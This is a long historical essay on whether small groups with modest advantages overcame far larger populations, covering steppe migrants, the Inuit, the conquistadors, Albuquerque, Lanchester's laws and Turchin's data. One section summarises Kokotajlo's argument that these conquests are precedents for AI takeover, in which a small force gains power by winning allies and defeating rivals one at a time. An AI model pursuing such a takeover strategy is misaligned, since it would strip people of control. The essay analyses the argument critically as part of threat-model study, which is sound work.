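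Three years later, *The Beaker Phenomenon and the Genomic Transformation of Northwest Europe* (Olalde, Brace and colleagues, 2018) added genetic data from 400 people, more than half of them from graves with the bell-shaped pots known as Beakers. The results varied greatly by region.

| Region and period | What the DNA shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, about 2500 BC | About 75% Yamnaya-like ancestry in four Corded Ware people | Haak and colleagues |
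| Germany, about 2500 to 1500 BC | 48 to 80% of ancestry from newcomers | Haak and colleagues |
| Britain, by 1500 to 1000 BC | At least 90% of ancestry from newcomers, give or take 2 points | Olalde and colleagues |
| Iberia, Beaker period | Steppe ancestry in only 8 of 32 people with Beaker graves | Olalde and colleagues |
| Iberia, after the migration | About 40% of ancestry from newcomers, but almost all Y chromosomes | Reich, speaking to Patel |

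Patel's claim that the Yamnaya killed off more than 90 per cent of Europeans does not match these figures. The highest is for Britain, where the newcomers were not Yamnaya. They came from somewhere near the lower Rhine around 2450 BC, after the Yamnaya culture had ended, and already had mixed ancestry. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers*, a 2026 study of southwestern England, reports that about a fifth of their ancestry came from European farmers.

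The figures also do not measure how many people were killed. The earlier people of Britain may often have cremated their dead, which would hide survivors from geneticists and make the change look faster than it was. Olalde and colleagues accept this but point out that the old ancestry never recovered. None of the 33 Neolithic men they tested had a Y chromosome from the R1b group, while more than 90 per cent of the 52 later men did.

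In Iberia, the newcomers' sons evidently had far more descendants than local men did. Reich compares this with Colombia, where, as a result of the Spanish conquest, 95 per cent of Y chromosomes are now European and 95 per cent of mitochondrial DNA is Native American. Other researchers have suggested that women in Iberia chose the newcomers. Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, shows nearly the opposite pattern. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* reports that newcomers replaced much of the islands' population but the old male lines persisted, which is hard to explain by an army of men with better weapons.

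The Yamnaya also did not carry their way of life across Europe themselves. According to Reich, they followed the grassland as far as the Hungarian plain and stopped at the forests. He thinks it most likely that Corded Ware men adopted some Yamnaya methods and had children with Yamnaya women, and that the resulting communities then expanded. This would explain why, as *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* notes, the Y chromosomes of known Yamnaya men are, with a few exceptions, not the ones found in Europeans after 3000 BC. If Reich is right, a neighbouring people gained more territory from the Yamnaya's advantage than the Yamnaya had.

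### Horses and wagons

*Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia* (Librado, Tressières and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that the steppe migrants travelled with large herds of horses, although the horse is the usual candidate for their decisive technology. The researchers examined 475 ancient horse genomes to find out when people began breeding horses for travel. They found signs that, around 2200 BC, breeders were mating close relatives and producing new generations faster. The same kind of horse then spread across Eurasia and replaced nearly every local breed. This was about 800 years after the steppe migration began and some 250 years after the migrants' descendants reached Britain.

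David Anthony, who has long argued that steppe people rode early, replied with two colleagues in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* (Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd 2026). They accept that a new kind of horse spread after 2200 BC but deny that riding began with it. Yamnaya horses supplied 95 per cent of the later breed's ancestry. Two Yamnaya people had horse milk proteins in the deposits on their teeth. At Mykhailivka in Ukraine, the largest excavated Yamnaya settlement, 37 per cent of the potsherds tested had traces of horse fat. Some Yamnaya skeletons also show wear that Trautmann and others attribute to habitual riding.

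Milk and fat are evidence that people kept or ate horses, but not that they rode them. The skeletons are better evidence of riding. However, other researchers dispute the diagnosis, and Anthony and colleagues are partly defending their own earlier work. Some Yamnaya people probably rode, but a few riders herding cattle would not have been anything like the mounted armies of later steppe empires.

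Anthony's account does not make the horse a decisive advantage either. He and his colleagues describe domestication as a slow process that was under way in three separate horse populations between 3500 and 3000 BC. One of these populations lived in central and southeastern Europe, among the people whom the migrants later displaced. If that is right, riding was neither a sudden advance nor exclusive to the steppe. If Librado and colleagues are right instead, large-scale horse travel came too late to help the migrants.

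Some researchers credit only the wagon, which Yamnaya people placed in their graves. A wagon could carry food, shelter and children into open grassland where nobody could farm, and cattle and sheep could feed a family there. Anthony and colleagues think such herders also needed horses to control large herds and to clear snow from winter pasture. Wagons, herds and horses were useful mainly in combination. They explain well how herders filled the steppe, but less well how their descendants replaced farmers in the forests of Germany or on an island.

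### Plague and the decline of the farmers

Disease may partly explain these replacements. Reich told Patel about a Danish-led team that sequenced DNA from about a hundred ancient people from the steppe and Europe. The team found DNA from *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, in 5 to 10 per cent of those who lived 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. This early form lacked the genes needed to spread through fleas, so people probably caught it from one another's breath.

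The true share of plague deaths was probably higher. When another team tested skeletons from London's plague pits of the 1300s, whose occupants had almost certainly died of plague, it found the bacterium in only about a quarter. If the test also missed three quarters of the prehistoric cases, plague killed 20 to 40 per cent of the people sampled. Reich estimates a quarter to a half, though he finds the figure hard to believe. The estimate depends on bacterial DNA surviving about as well in teeth several times older than the London skeletons.

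Plague also killed people on the steppe. Reich suggests that it may have come from rodents there and that long exposure may have given the herders some protection. The timing better supports a role for plague. In Scandinavian tombs from about 5,000 years ago, more than a tenth of the farmers had plague, across several generations, just before steppe people arrived.

Farming populations were shrinking in any case. *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* (2021) suggested that this decline, rather than mounted warfare, allowed the herders to spread. A tomb at Bury, near Paris, provides something close to a control experiment. Its builders disappeared during the decline, and by 2900 BC a different population had largely replaced them. According to *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026), the newcomers were other farmers from southern France and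 Iberia rather than steppe herders, so neighbours with much the same way of life could take over when a population collapsed.

The steppe expansion passes the dominance test in Britain and much of central Europe, but less clearly in Iberia. The newcomers often arrived suddenly, but none of the technologies that might explain this made a similarly sudden advance. The expansion also fails the attribution test, because herding, wagons, horses, disease and the farmers' decline all remain plausible causes, and Olalde and colleagues leave the question open. Exclusivity is doubtful, because the Corded Ware people seem to have copied what they needed from the Yamnaya, and the farmers may have had their own horses.

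### The Inuit and the Dorset

For the Arctic, we at least have a clear list of what the newcomers had. The Thule people, the ancestors of today's Inuit, spread from northern Alaska to Greenland within roughly the last thousand years. The Dorset, who had lived across much of that region before them, disappeared. Henrich told Patel that the Inuit had bows and arrows, which the Dorset lacked, as well as sled dogs and whaling boats. They also had social practices that kept distant communities in touch.

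The parts of this package support one another. A whale can feed a settlement through the winter, but hunting one requires a boat, suitable weapons and enough people who will work together. Dog sleds let hunters and traders cover long distances, and regular visits between communities let each relearn skills it has lost. A Dorset hunter who copied only the bow would still have lacked most of the advantage.

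Henrich thinks the gap had also grown because the Dorset, who once had better technology, began to lose tools as they spread out, their languages diverged and their communities lost contact. The Thule therefore did not need to invent anything spectacular for the Dorset to face several unfamiliar technologies at once. Bows and boats were ancient, and the Thule expansion did not depend on any advance in the world's best weapons.

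This case fails the suddenness test but passes on dominance. The package may pass the attribution test, though no single invention does. The case may also pass on exclusivity, because the Dorset apparently never adopted the package. These grades are provisional because, although Henrich says that the Inuit exterminated the Dorset, archaeologists disagree about how much the two peoples met. If the Dorset were already dying out, the newcomers' technology would explain less of the replacement.

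An expansion in Australia may have depended even less on tools. About 6,000 years ago, a population from the north began to spread, and it eventually occupied seven eighths of the continent. Henrich emphasises its social rules, which required people to marry someone who spoke another language. Many communities also met for months at a time to initiate young men, which gave them time to exchange tools and teach one another. Rivals would have found a network of marriages much harder to copy than a spear.

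### How population size could start a rapid advance

Henrich had published a mathematical model of this process in 2004 to explain why Tasmanians came to make fewer and simpler tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In the model, a population could also begin to advance without a key invention.

Suppose that every learner in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Copying is hard, so a typical learner ends up worse than the expert by an amount α. But results vary, and a few learners do better than the expert through luck or a useful mistake. The spread of the results is β. If they follow a particular bell-like curve with a long upper tail, which statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the average skill of the group changes in each generation by

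Δ*z* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a constant, about 0.577. The formula combines two effects. The best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the group's average, which gives the next generation a better model to copy. Copying then costs the average learner α − βε. Skill grows if the first amount is larger than the second.

If α is six times β, the skill gained and lost each generation are equal when ln *N* is 6 − 0.577, or 5.423, which makes *N* about 226. With β set to one unit of skill, a group of 100 learners loses about 0.8 units per generation, while a group of 500 gains about 0.8, even if its members are no cleverer.

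Slow population growth can therefore turn a decline in skill into a rise. If a group of 100 learners grows by 1 per cent per generation, it crosses the threshold after about 82 generations, or some 2,000 years. Skill rises very slowly at first. But if better skills feed more people, the population grows faster, and a larger population improves its skills faster still. Reich described the same feedback to Patel as a "runaway process" that starts above a critical mass. An archaeologist who found only the later stages might reasonably conclude that the group had discovered something.

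Difficult skills need more learners. If α is seven times β instead of six, the threshold rises from about 226 learners to about 616. A group that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours should therefore lose its most difficult techniques first and keep the simple ones. Henrich thinks roughly this happened in Tasmania and among the Dorset.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that population size does not explain the archaeological record. They argued that children in many small societies learn mainly from parents and other relatives, not from the best expert in the population. They also found only weak and inconsistent evidence that larger populations have more complex tools. Among hunter-gatherers, the environment may matter more, since people who depend on risky hunting in a harsh climate need more elaborate equipment.

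The objection about learning challenges a central assumption of the model. If everyone copies only a parent, the term with ln *N* disappears and, with the same numbers as before, skill falls by about 5.4 units per generation, whether the group has a hundred members or a million. That result is too pessimistic, because people who learn from their parents do not lose every difficult skill. Learners probably do something in between, such as starting with a parent's method and later borrowing from an admired neighbour. Population size would then still matter, but the figure of 226 would have no special significance.

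The expansion out of Africa seems to conflict with the model because its founders were few, and the model predicts that a small, isolated group would have been losing skills when it was about to expand across Eurasia. But *N* is the number of people who can learn from the same expert, which may be much larger than the number whose descendants survive. Henrich notes that groups were already exchanging goods at that time. If they also shared techniques, a few hundred people could have drawn on the knowledge of thousands, most of whom left no trace in the DNA of people outside Africa.

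## Conquest by small forces: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Unlike anyone involved in the population replacements of prehistory, many of the Europeans who conquered parts of America and Asia in the early sixteenth century left written accounts, as did some of the people they defeated. Historians can therefore follow these conquests almost month by month and ask which advantages mattered at each stage. Patel says that the Spaniards won battles while outnumbered 100 to 1, or even 1,000 to 1.

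### Three conquests in one generation

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts his force at about 400 soldiers, while Bernal Díaz, one of the soldiers, remembered 508 soldiers and about a hundred sailors. The Aztec empire had perhaps 6 million people. Three allied cities, the strongest of which was Tenochtitlan, ruled it and collected tribute from hundreds of conquered towns. Cortés fought the independent state of Tlaxcala, which the Aztecs had been trying to subdue for decades, and then allied with it. In November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan as the guest of its ruler, Moctezuma, and later took him hostage.

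The next year the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its men. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fled on the night of 30 June 1520. Cortés reported 150 Spanish deaths, but Díaz counted more than 860 in the escape and the days that followed. In 1521 Cortés returned with about 900 Spaniards, thirteen small warships for the lake around the city, and an army of native warriors that historians estimate at 75,000 to 200,000. Tenochtitlan surrendered that August.

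The University of Warwick's *The Conquest of the Mainland* quotes the historian Inga Clendinnen, who asked how Spaniards "never numbering much more than four hundred or so" could have won. Her number fits the first march inland, but the Spanish force at the final siege was more than twice as large.

Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire, which had some 10 million inhabitants, with about 180 men. On 16 November 1532 he ambushed the emperor, Atahualpa, in the town of Cajamarca. Pizarro had 106 men on foot and 62 on horses, according to Fourie's *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?* Atahualpa had brought 6,000 unarmed followers, and about 2,000 of them died, but no Spaniards did. Swords, lances and the crush of the crowd probably killed most of them, because the Spaniards had only a handful of guns, though Fourie attributes the deaths to volleys of gunfire. Pizarro later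 executed Atahualpa, even though he had paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver.

The Spaniards took Cuzco, the Inca capital, in November 1533. Their puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and besieged them there. The siege failed. *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)* (Wiener, 2019) describes the guerrilla war that continued for 36 years in the forests to the north.

The third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, fought for Portugal in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He wanted to control the spice trade by occupying the ports it passed through. He captured Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, lost it within months and took it again the same year. In 1511 he captured Malacca, which commanded the strait on the route between the Indian Ocean and China. In 1515 he brought Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, under firm Portuguese control.

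### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used these conquests to argue against an assumption he had met in discussions of AI, that anyone who takes over the world must first have more power than everyone else combined. If that were true, a would-be conqueror would have to start out as something like a great power, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. His argument has six premises.

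1. Each commander began with a tiny share of his opponents' resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had.
2. Each conquered a great deal within a few years, with little help from home, while knowing little about the region and quarrelling with other Europeans.
3. Luck is a poor explanation, because all three came from the same small part of the world at about the same time.
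4. Their technology was better, but not overwhelming. Their enemies could kill armoured men, and guns were few and slow.
5. Equipment alone would not have been enough. If Cortés had armed and trained 500 local warriors and then left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico.
6. The missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests.

He concludes that a small force with modest advantages in technology and cunning can sometimes take over a region thousands of times its size.

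In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued that a military takeover is mainly a matter of persuading people to obey. A conqueror defeats one rival, gains allies, and uses them against the next, so he only has to be stronger than the rival he is currently facing, rather than all of them at once. Some rivals join him without a fight because they expect him to win.

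When he wrote the essay, Kokotajlo had read little more than encyclopedia articles about the conquests. He later read several histories and said they had not changed his mind. Some of his details need correcting, especially those about Asia. He wrote that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but Hormuz was not yet secure, and Albuquerque never captured Aden, the port that guards the entrance to the Red Sea. The talk also credits the Portuguese under Albuquerque with defeating the Ottoman Empire at sea. But Albuquerque's predecessor won the great naval victory of the period, at Diu in 1509, mainly against a fleet from Egypt, which the Ottomans did not yet rule.

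The fifth premise is a thought experiment, so how convincing it is depends on which warriors the reader imagines. It isn't obvious that five hundred Tlaxcalans with steel swords and horses would have done worse than Cortés. They would have lacked his experience of conquest, but they would have known the language and the country, and they would have had the support of a state that already wanted to destroy Tenochtitlan.

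### Native allies

Historians object most strongly to the usual account of the odds, in which a few hundred Spaniards destroyed an empire. A World History Encyclopedia summary of Stefan Rinke's history of the conquest calls this story "an old chestnut". In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall traced it to the conquistadors themselves. They wrote reports to the king asking for offices and pensions, so they had good reason to describe their own deeds at length, mention their allies briefly and exaggerate the number of their enemies.

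If Cortés had 900 Spaniards and between 75,000 and 200,000 allies at the siege of Tenochtitlan, Patel's figure of 99 per cent native fighters is about right. His Tlaxcalan allies had their own war against the Aztecs, and in Restall's view they used the Spaniards at least as much as the Spaniards used them. They also supplied food, porters and a safe place to retreat to after the disaster of June 1520. The thirteen warships reached the lake only because thousands of Tlaxcalans carried the ships' timbers over the mountains.

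Pizarro had fewer allies at first, but the Incas had conquered most of their empire within the previous century, and many of their subjects wanted them gone. The Cañari and the Huanca joined the Spaniards early. In India, a Hindu privateer named Timoji encouraged Albuquerque to attack Goa and brought men to help. As the writer Charles C. Mann told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, empires are usually more fragile than they look, and there is always fighting at the top.

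Kokotajlo accepts all this and counts it in his favour, since he thinks takeovers happen by gaining allies. He also asked the harder question of why the Spaniards, and not the Tlaxcalans, ended up in charge. The Spaniards were divided too, and an ambitious local ruler could have set one Spanish faction against another. His answer is only partly that the Spaniards were more cunning.

The Spaniards' ships probably mattered more. Infobae's *Del flagelo de la viruela a la costumbre azteca de bañarse* (2026) reports that about 300,000 Spaniards came to the Americas between 1492 and 1600. The Tlaxcalans had no comparable source of reinforcements. Spain could also fail repeatedly, because it lost a few hundred men in a failed expedition, while the Aztecs could not sail to Cuba to stop the next one. If each expedition had only a one-in-five chance of overthrowing an empire, independent of the others,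 the probability that at least one of ten would succeed was 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

Spanish rule was also less complete than the fall of the capitals suggests. At first the new rulers spoke none of the local languages, so they governed through native nobles and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Tlaxcala kept special privileges for generations. Many villagers in central Mexico exchanged one distant ruler for another in 1521 and felt the full effect of the conquest only over the following decades.

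### Disease and civil war

The other main objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that the conquests succeeded mainly because of smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa. Native Americans had never been exposed to these diseases and had no immunity to them. *What – or who – wiped out most of the indigenous people of the Americas?* (2026), an article by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that smallpox killed a third of the remaining native people of Hispaniola in 1518 and reached the mainland in 1520. Many scholars believe that by 1600 the native population of the Americas had fallen by as much as 90 per cent.

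Kokotajlo replied that such a loss would not change his conclusion much. If an empire was 10,000 times the size of the force that defeated it, and disease had already cut the empire's strength by 90 per cent, the force still overcame odds of 1,000 to 1. His critics answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses far more than 90 per cent of its power, because too few people are left to pass on orders, collect food or replace dead commanders.

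Both sides were using a loss of 90 per cent, which is too high for the years of the conquests. That loss took a century and several epidemics, and the two empires fell in 1521 and 1533. Infobae puts the deaths from the first smallpox epidemic in Mexico at three to four million. That would be more than half of the 6 million people in Patel's estimate of the empire, but the two figures may cover different areas, and estimates of the population before the conquest differ enormously. If the death rate was closer to the one-third reported from Hispaniola, the epidemic reduced odds of 100 to 1 only to about 67 to 1. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, including one of the rulers of Tlaxcala.

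Disease could do further damage by killing rulers. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan between September and December 1520 and killed Cuitláhuac, who had succeeded Moctezuma and driven the Spaniards out. His successor had only a few months to win over the subject towns before Cortés came back. Several of those towns had also lost their rulers, and Cortés helped choose the replacements.

In Peru the disease arrived before the Spaniards. The emperor Huayna Capac and his son Ninan Cuyochi both died of an illness that, according to Gavi, was very probably smallpox. Two other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. The war had killed many experienced soldiers and left Huáscar's supporters in Cuzco ready to welcome anyone who removed Atahualpa. Before reading the histories, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*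 that disease would turn out to matter in Peru mostly because it reduced the number of native troops and started this war. That seems about right, but Pizarro was very lucky to arrive when he did, which counts against the argument that luck doesn't explain the conquest.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and captured its ruler before the smallpox epidemic, so he did not need smallpox to get that far. But he also lost the city before the epidemic and conquered it only afterwards. He had warships and many more allies the second time, so smallpox may not have made the difference.

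Kokotajlo's best reply is that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia, where people had lived with smallpox for many centuries and tropical diseases killed Europeans in large numbers. A small European force could therefore win important victories without an epidemic. But Albuquerque captured ports that his ships could supply and defend. He did not overthrow Vijayanagara, the great empire of southern India, or any other large inland state. Small European forces destroyed two inland empires in America and none in Asia at the time, which suggests that disease was important in the American conquests.

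A later case supports Kokotajlo's argument more strongly. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the English East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 men, two thirds of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Clive had conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's commanders, who kept his troops out of the battle and became the new ruler. The Company soon controlled the taxes of one of the richest regions in the world, and no epidemic had weakened Bengal first.

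### Steel, horses and news

Kokotajlo ranked steel armour first among the Spaniards' technologies, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he had only 20 per cent confidence in this order. He wrote that the arquebus, an early gun, took up to two minutes to reload and that most of the fighting was with swords. The Aztecs' main close-combat weapon was a wooden club edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that is sharper than steel but shatters against it. The club also needed room to swing, while a Spaniard could thrust with his sword in a crowd.

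In the talk, Kokotajlo said that many Spaniards switched to Aztec cotton armour, and took this as a sign that steel armour was not much better. According to *Завоевывая Новый свет европейцы отказались от своих доспехов*, an article in the Ukrainian magazine Фокус, many of them wore both, with a steel breastplate over or under the padded cotton. Cotton was lighter, did not rust, was easy to replace in any village and worked well against enemies who had no steel. An Aztec in the same cotton still had to face a steel sword, so we can't infer much from the switch about who had the better equipment overall.

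Horses let a few dozen men break up a formation, chase those who fled and escape when a battle went badly. They were most useful on open ground. In 1536 Quizo Yupanqui, one of Manco's generals, trapped several columns of Spanish cavalry in mountain gorges and destroyed them with boulders. Manco himself learned to ride. The Incas had learned to counter cavalry, but by then they had lost their capital, and many of their former subjects were fighting for Spain.

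The Incas could have responded to the Spanish sooner if anyone had warned them. In his interview with Patel, the military historian Si Sheppard discussed why the Aztecs and the Incas did not learn from each other. Eleven years passed between the fall of Tenochtitlan and the ambush at Cajamarca, but the two empires had no regular contact. Pizarro did know what had happened in Mexico, and he seized Atahualpa much as Cortés had seized Moctezuma. Kidnapping a ruler was by then a routine Spanish method, first used in the Caribbean, but Atahualpa had never faced it before.

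The Spaniards got this advantage from practice. They had met dozens of unfamiliar societies in thirty years, while the Incas had never met people from another continent. Patel titled the last part of the interview "Diplomacy was just as important as technology", but much of that diplomatic skill depended on a technology too, because only people with ocean-going ships could have gained so much experience of first meetings. The geographer Jared Diamond has suggested that the advantage came from writing, but commenters on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that Pizarro could not read and that the Aztecs, who did have writing, lost their ruler in the same way.

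The ships had improved slowly. Sheppard told Patel that Portuguese captains reported on winds, tides and coasts for generations, each adding to what the last had learned, until they could sail round Africa to India.

### What the odds require

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better soldiers must be to defeat a larger force. Suppose *A* soldiers fight *B* soldiers. Each soldier who is in a position to strike disables *a* opponents an hour if he is on the first side, and *b* if he is on the second.

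In a narrow street or on a causeway, only a few soldiers from each side can fight at once. Call this number *k*. Every hour the first side then loses *bk* soldiers and the second loses *ak*, however many are waiting behind. The first side outlasts the second if

*aA* > *bB*

This is Lanchester's linear law. If the enemy is 100 times as numerous, each soldier must be more than 100 times as effective.

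When everyone can strike at once, as archers can on open ground, losses depend on the full size of the opposing force:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other gives *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*, so the quantity *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle. The first side wins if

*aA*² > *bB*²

Under the square law, the larger side benefits from its numbers twice, because it strikes more blows and spreads the blows it receives among more soldiers. At odds of 100 to 1, each soldier on the smaller side must be more than 10,000 times as effective as an enemy soldier for the smaller side to win.

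A man in steel armour might conceivably disable 100 lightly armed opponents for each loss on his own side if only a few could reach him at a time, but no sixteenth-century soldier was worth 10,000. The Spaniards therefore had to keep their enemies from all striking at once, and most of their advantages helped with this. Armour made arrows and sling stones from the rear ranks much less dangerous. Cavalry scattered formations before they could surround anyone. The square at Cajamarca had walls and narrow exits, and Atahualpa's followers had no weapons, so *b* was close to zero and their number hardly mattered.

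Ferdinand Magellan was defeated and killed in a battle where these conditions did not hold. In April 1521, four months before Tenochtitlan fell, he waded ashore on the Philippine island of Mactan with 49 men, having told his local allies to stay in their boats and watch. According to Antonio Pigafetta, who was with him, more than 1,500 warriors attacked from the front and both sides. To match them, each of Magellan's men had to be worth about 31 opponents by the linear law and about 940 by the square law. The islanders noticed that the Europeans wore no armour on their legs and aimed there.

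Allies change the calculation more than better weapons do. Suppose 500 Spaniards face 50,000 enemies. If the Spaniards make up 1 per cent of their own army, as they roughly did in 1521, they have 49,500 allies and the two armies are the same size. The Spaniards then no longer need to be 100 times as good as their enemies. If each is worth ten native soldiers, the linear law makes their army 9 per cent stronger than the other, and it wins. Patel's two numbers, odds of 100 to 1 and an army that was 99 per cent native, therefore largely cancel out when they describe the same battle. Often they did not describe the same battle. In 1519, for example, the Spaniards fought the Tlaxcalans with only a few hundred allies. But we know the size of the Tlaxcalan army mainly from Spaniards. If they exaggerated it tenfold, the true odds were 10 to 1, and the square law requires a 100-fold advantage per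 soldier instead of a 10,000-fold one.

To illustrate Kokotajlo's account of growing alliances, suppose every victory attracts enough allies to double the army. A force of 500 then passes 50,000 after seven victories. One commenter on his talk compared this to an epidemic. Once an advantage is large enough for each victory to lead to another, the extent of the conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer, not on the size of the advantage. The conquest is then most vulnerable at the beginning, when the force is small and one defeat would end it. Cortés came close to such a defeat more than once.

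Lanchester assumed that both sides fight until one has nobody left. Real armies usually break and run much earlier, and soldiers who run are easy to kill. His equations also leave out the possibility that capturing a commander stops his army from fighting. Tens of thousands of Atahualpa's soldiers were camped near Cajamarca on the day of the ambush, and they did not attack while he was a prisoner. At Tenochtitlan, smallpox weakened the defenders, as did hunger and thirst after Cortés cut off their food and fresh water. We can use Lanchester's laws to rule out the idea that better swords alone defeated whole empires in open battle, but not to work out how much each of the other causes contributed.

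### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo's third premise depends on how many attempts there were. Asked about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Others were defeated by the people they tried to conquer. Juan Ponce de León died in 1521 after a battle in Florida. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. Hernando de Soto had helped capture Atahualpa, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo considers an advantage. In 1539 he took some 600 men and over 200 horses into what is now the southeastern United States. He died there three years later, and about half of his men returned without having conquered anything.

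Albuquerque's greatest failure was at Aden in 1513. His men tried to climb the walls, but so many crowded onto the ladders that the ladders broke, and he had to withdraw. Without Aden, Portugal could not close the Red Sea, and spices continued to reach Egypt and Venice by the old route.

The Mapuche of southern Chile show most clearly what happens when defenders have time to learn. Spaniards under Pedro de Valdivia invaded their country in the 1540s and founded several towns. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had worked as Valdivia's groom, learned how horses tired and how the Spaniards fought. He returned to his people and taught them to attack in successive waves so that the cavalry could not rest. In December 1553 the Mapuche killed Valdivia and everyone with him. They soon had cavalry of their own. After another major uprising in 1598, the Spaniards abandoned all their towns south of the Biobío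 river, and in 1641 they accepted the river as a frontier. The Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army conquered them in the second half of the nineteenth century.

Epidemics killed many Mapuche too, so disease and steel weapons together were not enough to conquer them. The Mapuche had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to besiege, so a Spaniard who captured one chief still had to deal with all the others. In Mexico and Peru, people were used to paying tribute to a distant ruler, and whoever took his place could keep collecting it. Centralised states may have been easier for a small force to take over than looser societies with far fewer people, though two empires are too few to prove it.

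### Grading the conquests

None of the technologies was a sudden advance relative to the worldwide trend. Blacksmiths in the Near East had been making iron weapons for some 2,500 years, soldiers had ridden horses for almost as long, and European ships had improved gradually.

| | Suddenness | Dominance | Attribution | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mexico, 1519–1521** | Fails, though the gap was sudden for the Aztecs | Passes | Fails for technology alone | Passes |
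| **Peru, 1532–1572** | Fails, though the gap was sudden for the Incas | Passes, after a long war | Fails for technology alone | Mostly passes, since the Incas adapted too late |
| **Indian Ocean, 1507–1515** | Fails | Partly passes, at sea and in some ports | Partly passes, for ships with heavy guns | Partly passes, since rivals had guns but few such ships |
| **Southern Chile, from the 1540s** | Fails | Fails | Does not apply | Fails |

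The attribution grades for Mexico and Peru are the most open to dispute. Restall credits the conquests to disease, native disunity and steel, and thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. If he is right, the Spaniards could not have won without their technology, and Kokotajlo is right that a moderate advantage can be enough. But without an epidemic or a native war to exploit, a Spanish army with the same swords and horses would probably have failed, as Soto's did.

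## Military innovations and how long their advantage lasted

If history runs in cycles, each new way of fighting should make its first users dominant until somebody finds the next one. The Spanish conquests are too few and too close together to test this. A fair test requires tracking many innovations across many societies over thousands of years. Peter Turchin, a biologist who took up the mathematical study of history, has attempted such a test with a large group of colleagues.

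### Horses, iron and the size of states

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500 as a grid of farming communities that attack and absorb one another. Communities near the steppe get horse-based weapons first, and the weapons then spread outwards. Where they arrive, war becomes more intense, and communities tend to survive only if they have institutions that hold many people together. The simulation explains 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states existed. A version without the spread of weapons explains 16 per cent.

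The simulation used only rough dates for the spread of horses. Turchin, Currie and Turner (2016), in *Mapping the Spread of Mounted Warfare*, worked out more precise dates, century by century. They count a society once riders make up at least 5 per cent of its army, and they date the first mounted warfare to about 1000 BC, on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas. Domestic horses had by then been spreading across Eurasia for more than a thousand years, but the historian Robert Drews argues that riders could not control a horse well enough in battle until they had the jointed bronze bit. Assyrian carvings from the ninth century BC show horsemen still working in pairs, so that one could shoot while the other controlled both horses. Cavalry became common in northern China in the fourth century BC and reached Japan in the fourth century AD.

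Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, asked what makes military technology advance. They used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to score 373 of them in 35 regions by which of 46 military technologies each one had. They then looked for conditions that predicted a region's score a century later. One idea they tested is that technology grows in proportion to both the number of possible inventors and the stock of earlier inventions:

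d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*

Here *T* is the level of technology, *N* is the world's population and *k* is a constant. With the same technology, twice as many people should make progress twice as fast. World population predicted progress, as did iron, cavalry and a region's closeness to the Silk Routes across Asia. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. Around AD 300, for example, Arabia had no large states but adopted many of the weapons used elsewhere in Eurasia, because trade connected it with Persia and Rome.

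These results favour levelling up. Most of the leading regions advanced roughly together, latecomers sped up until they caught up, and regions increasingly had the same weapons. However, Turchin and colleagues could not tell how often latecomers copied their neighbours' weapons and how often the neighbours conquered them and brought the weapons along, so the data would look much the same whether a people learned in time to defend themselves or were defeated.

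Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, then tested whether military technology makes states larger. They compared 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class conflict and religion, in more than 100,000 combinations. The combination of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of a society's size and complexity a century later. Agriculture and other military technology also mattered. Their equation for size is

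*S*ₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2*S*ₜ − 0.04*S*ₜ² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*W*

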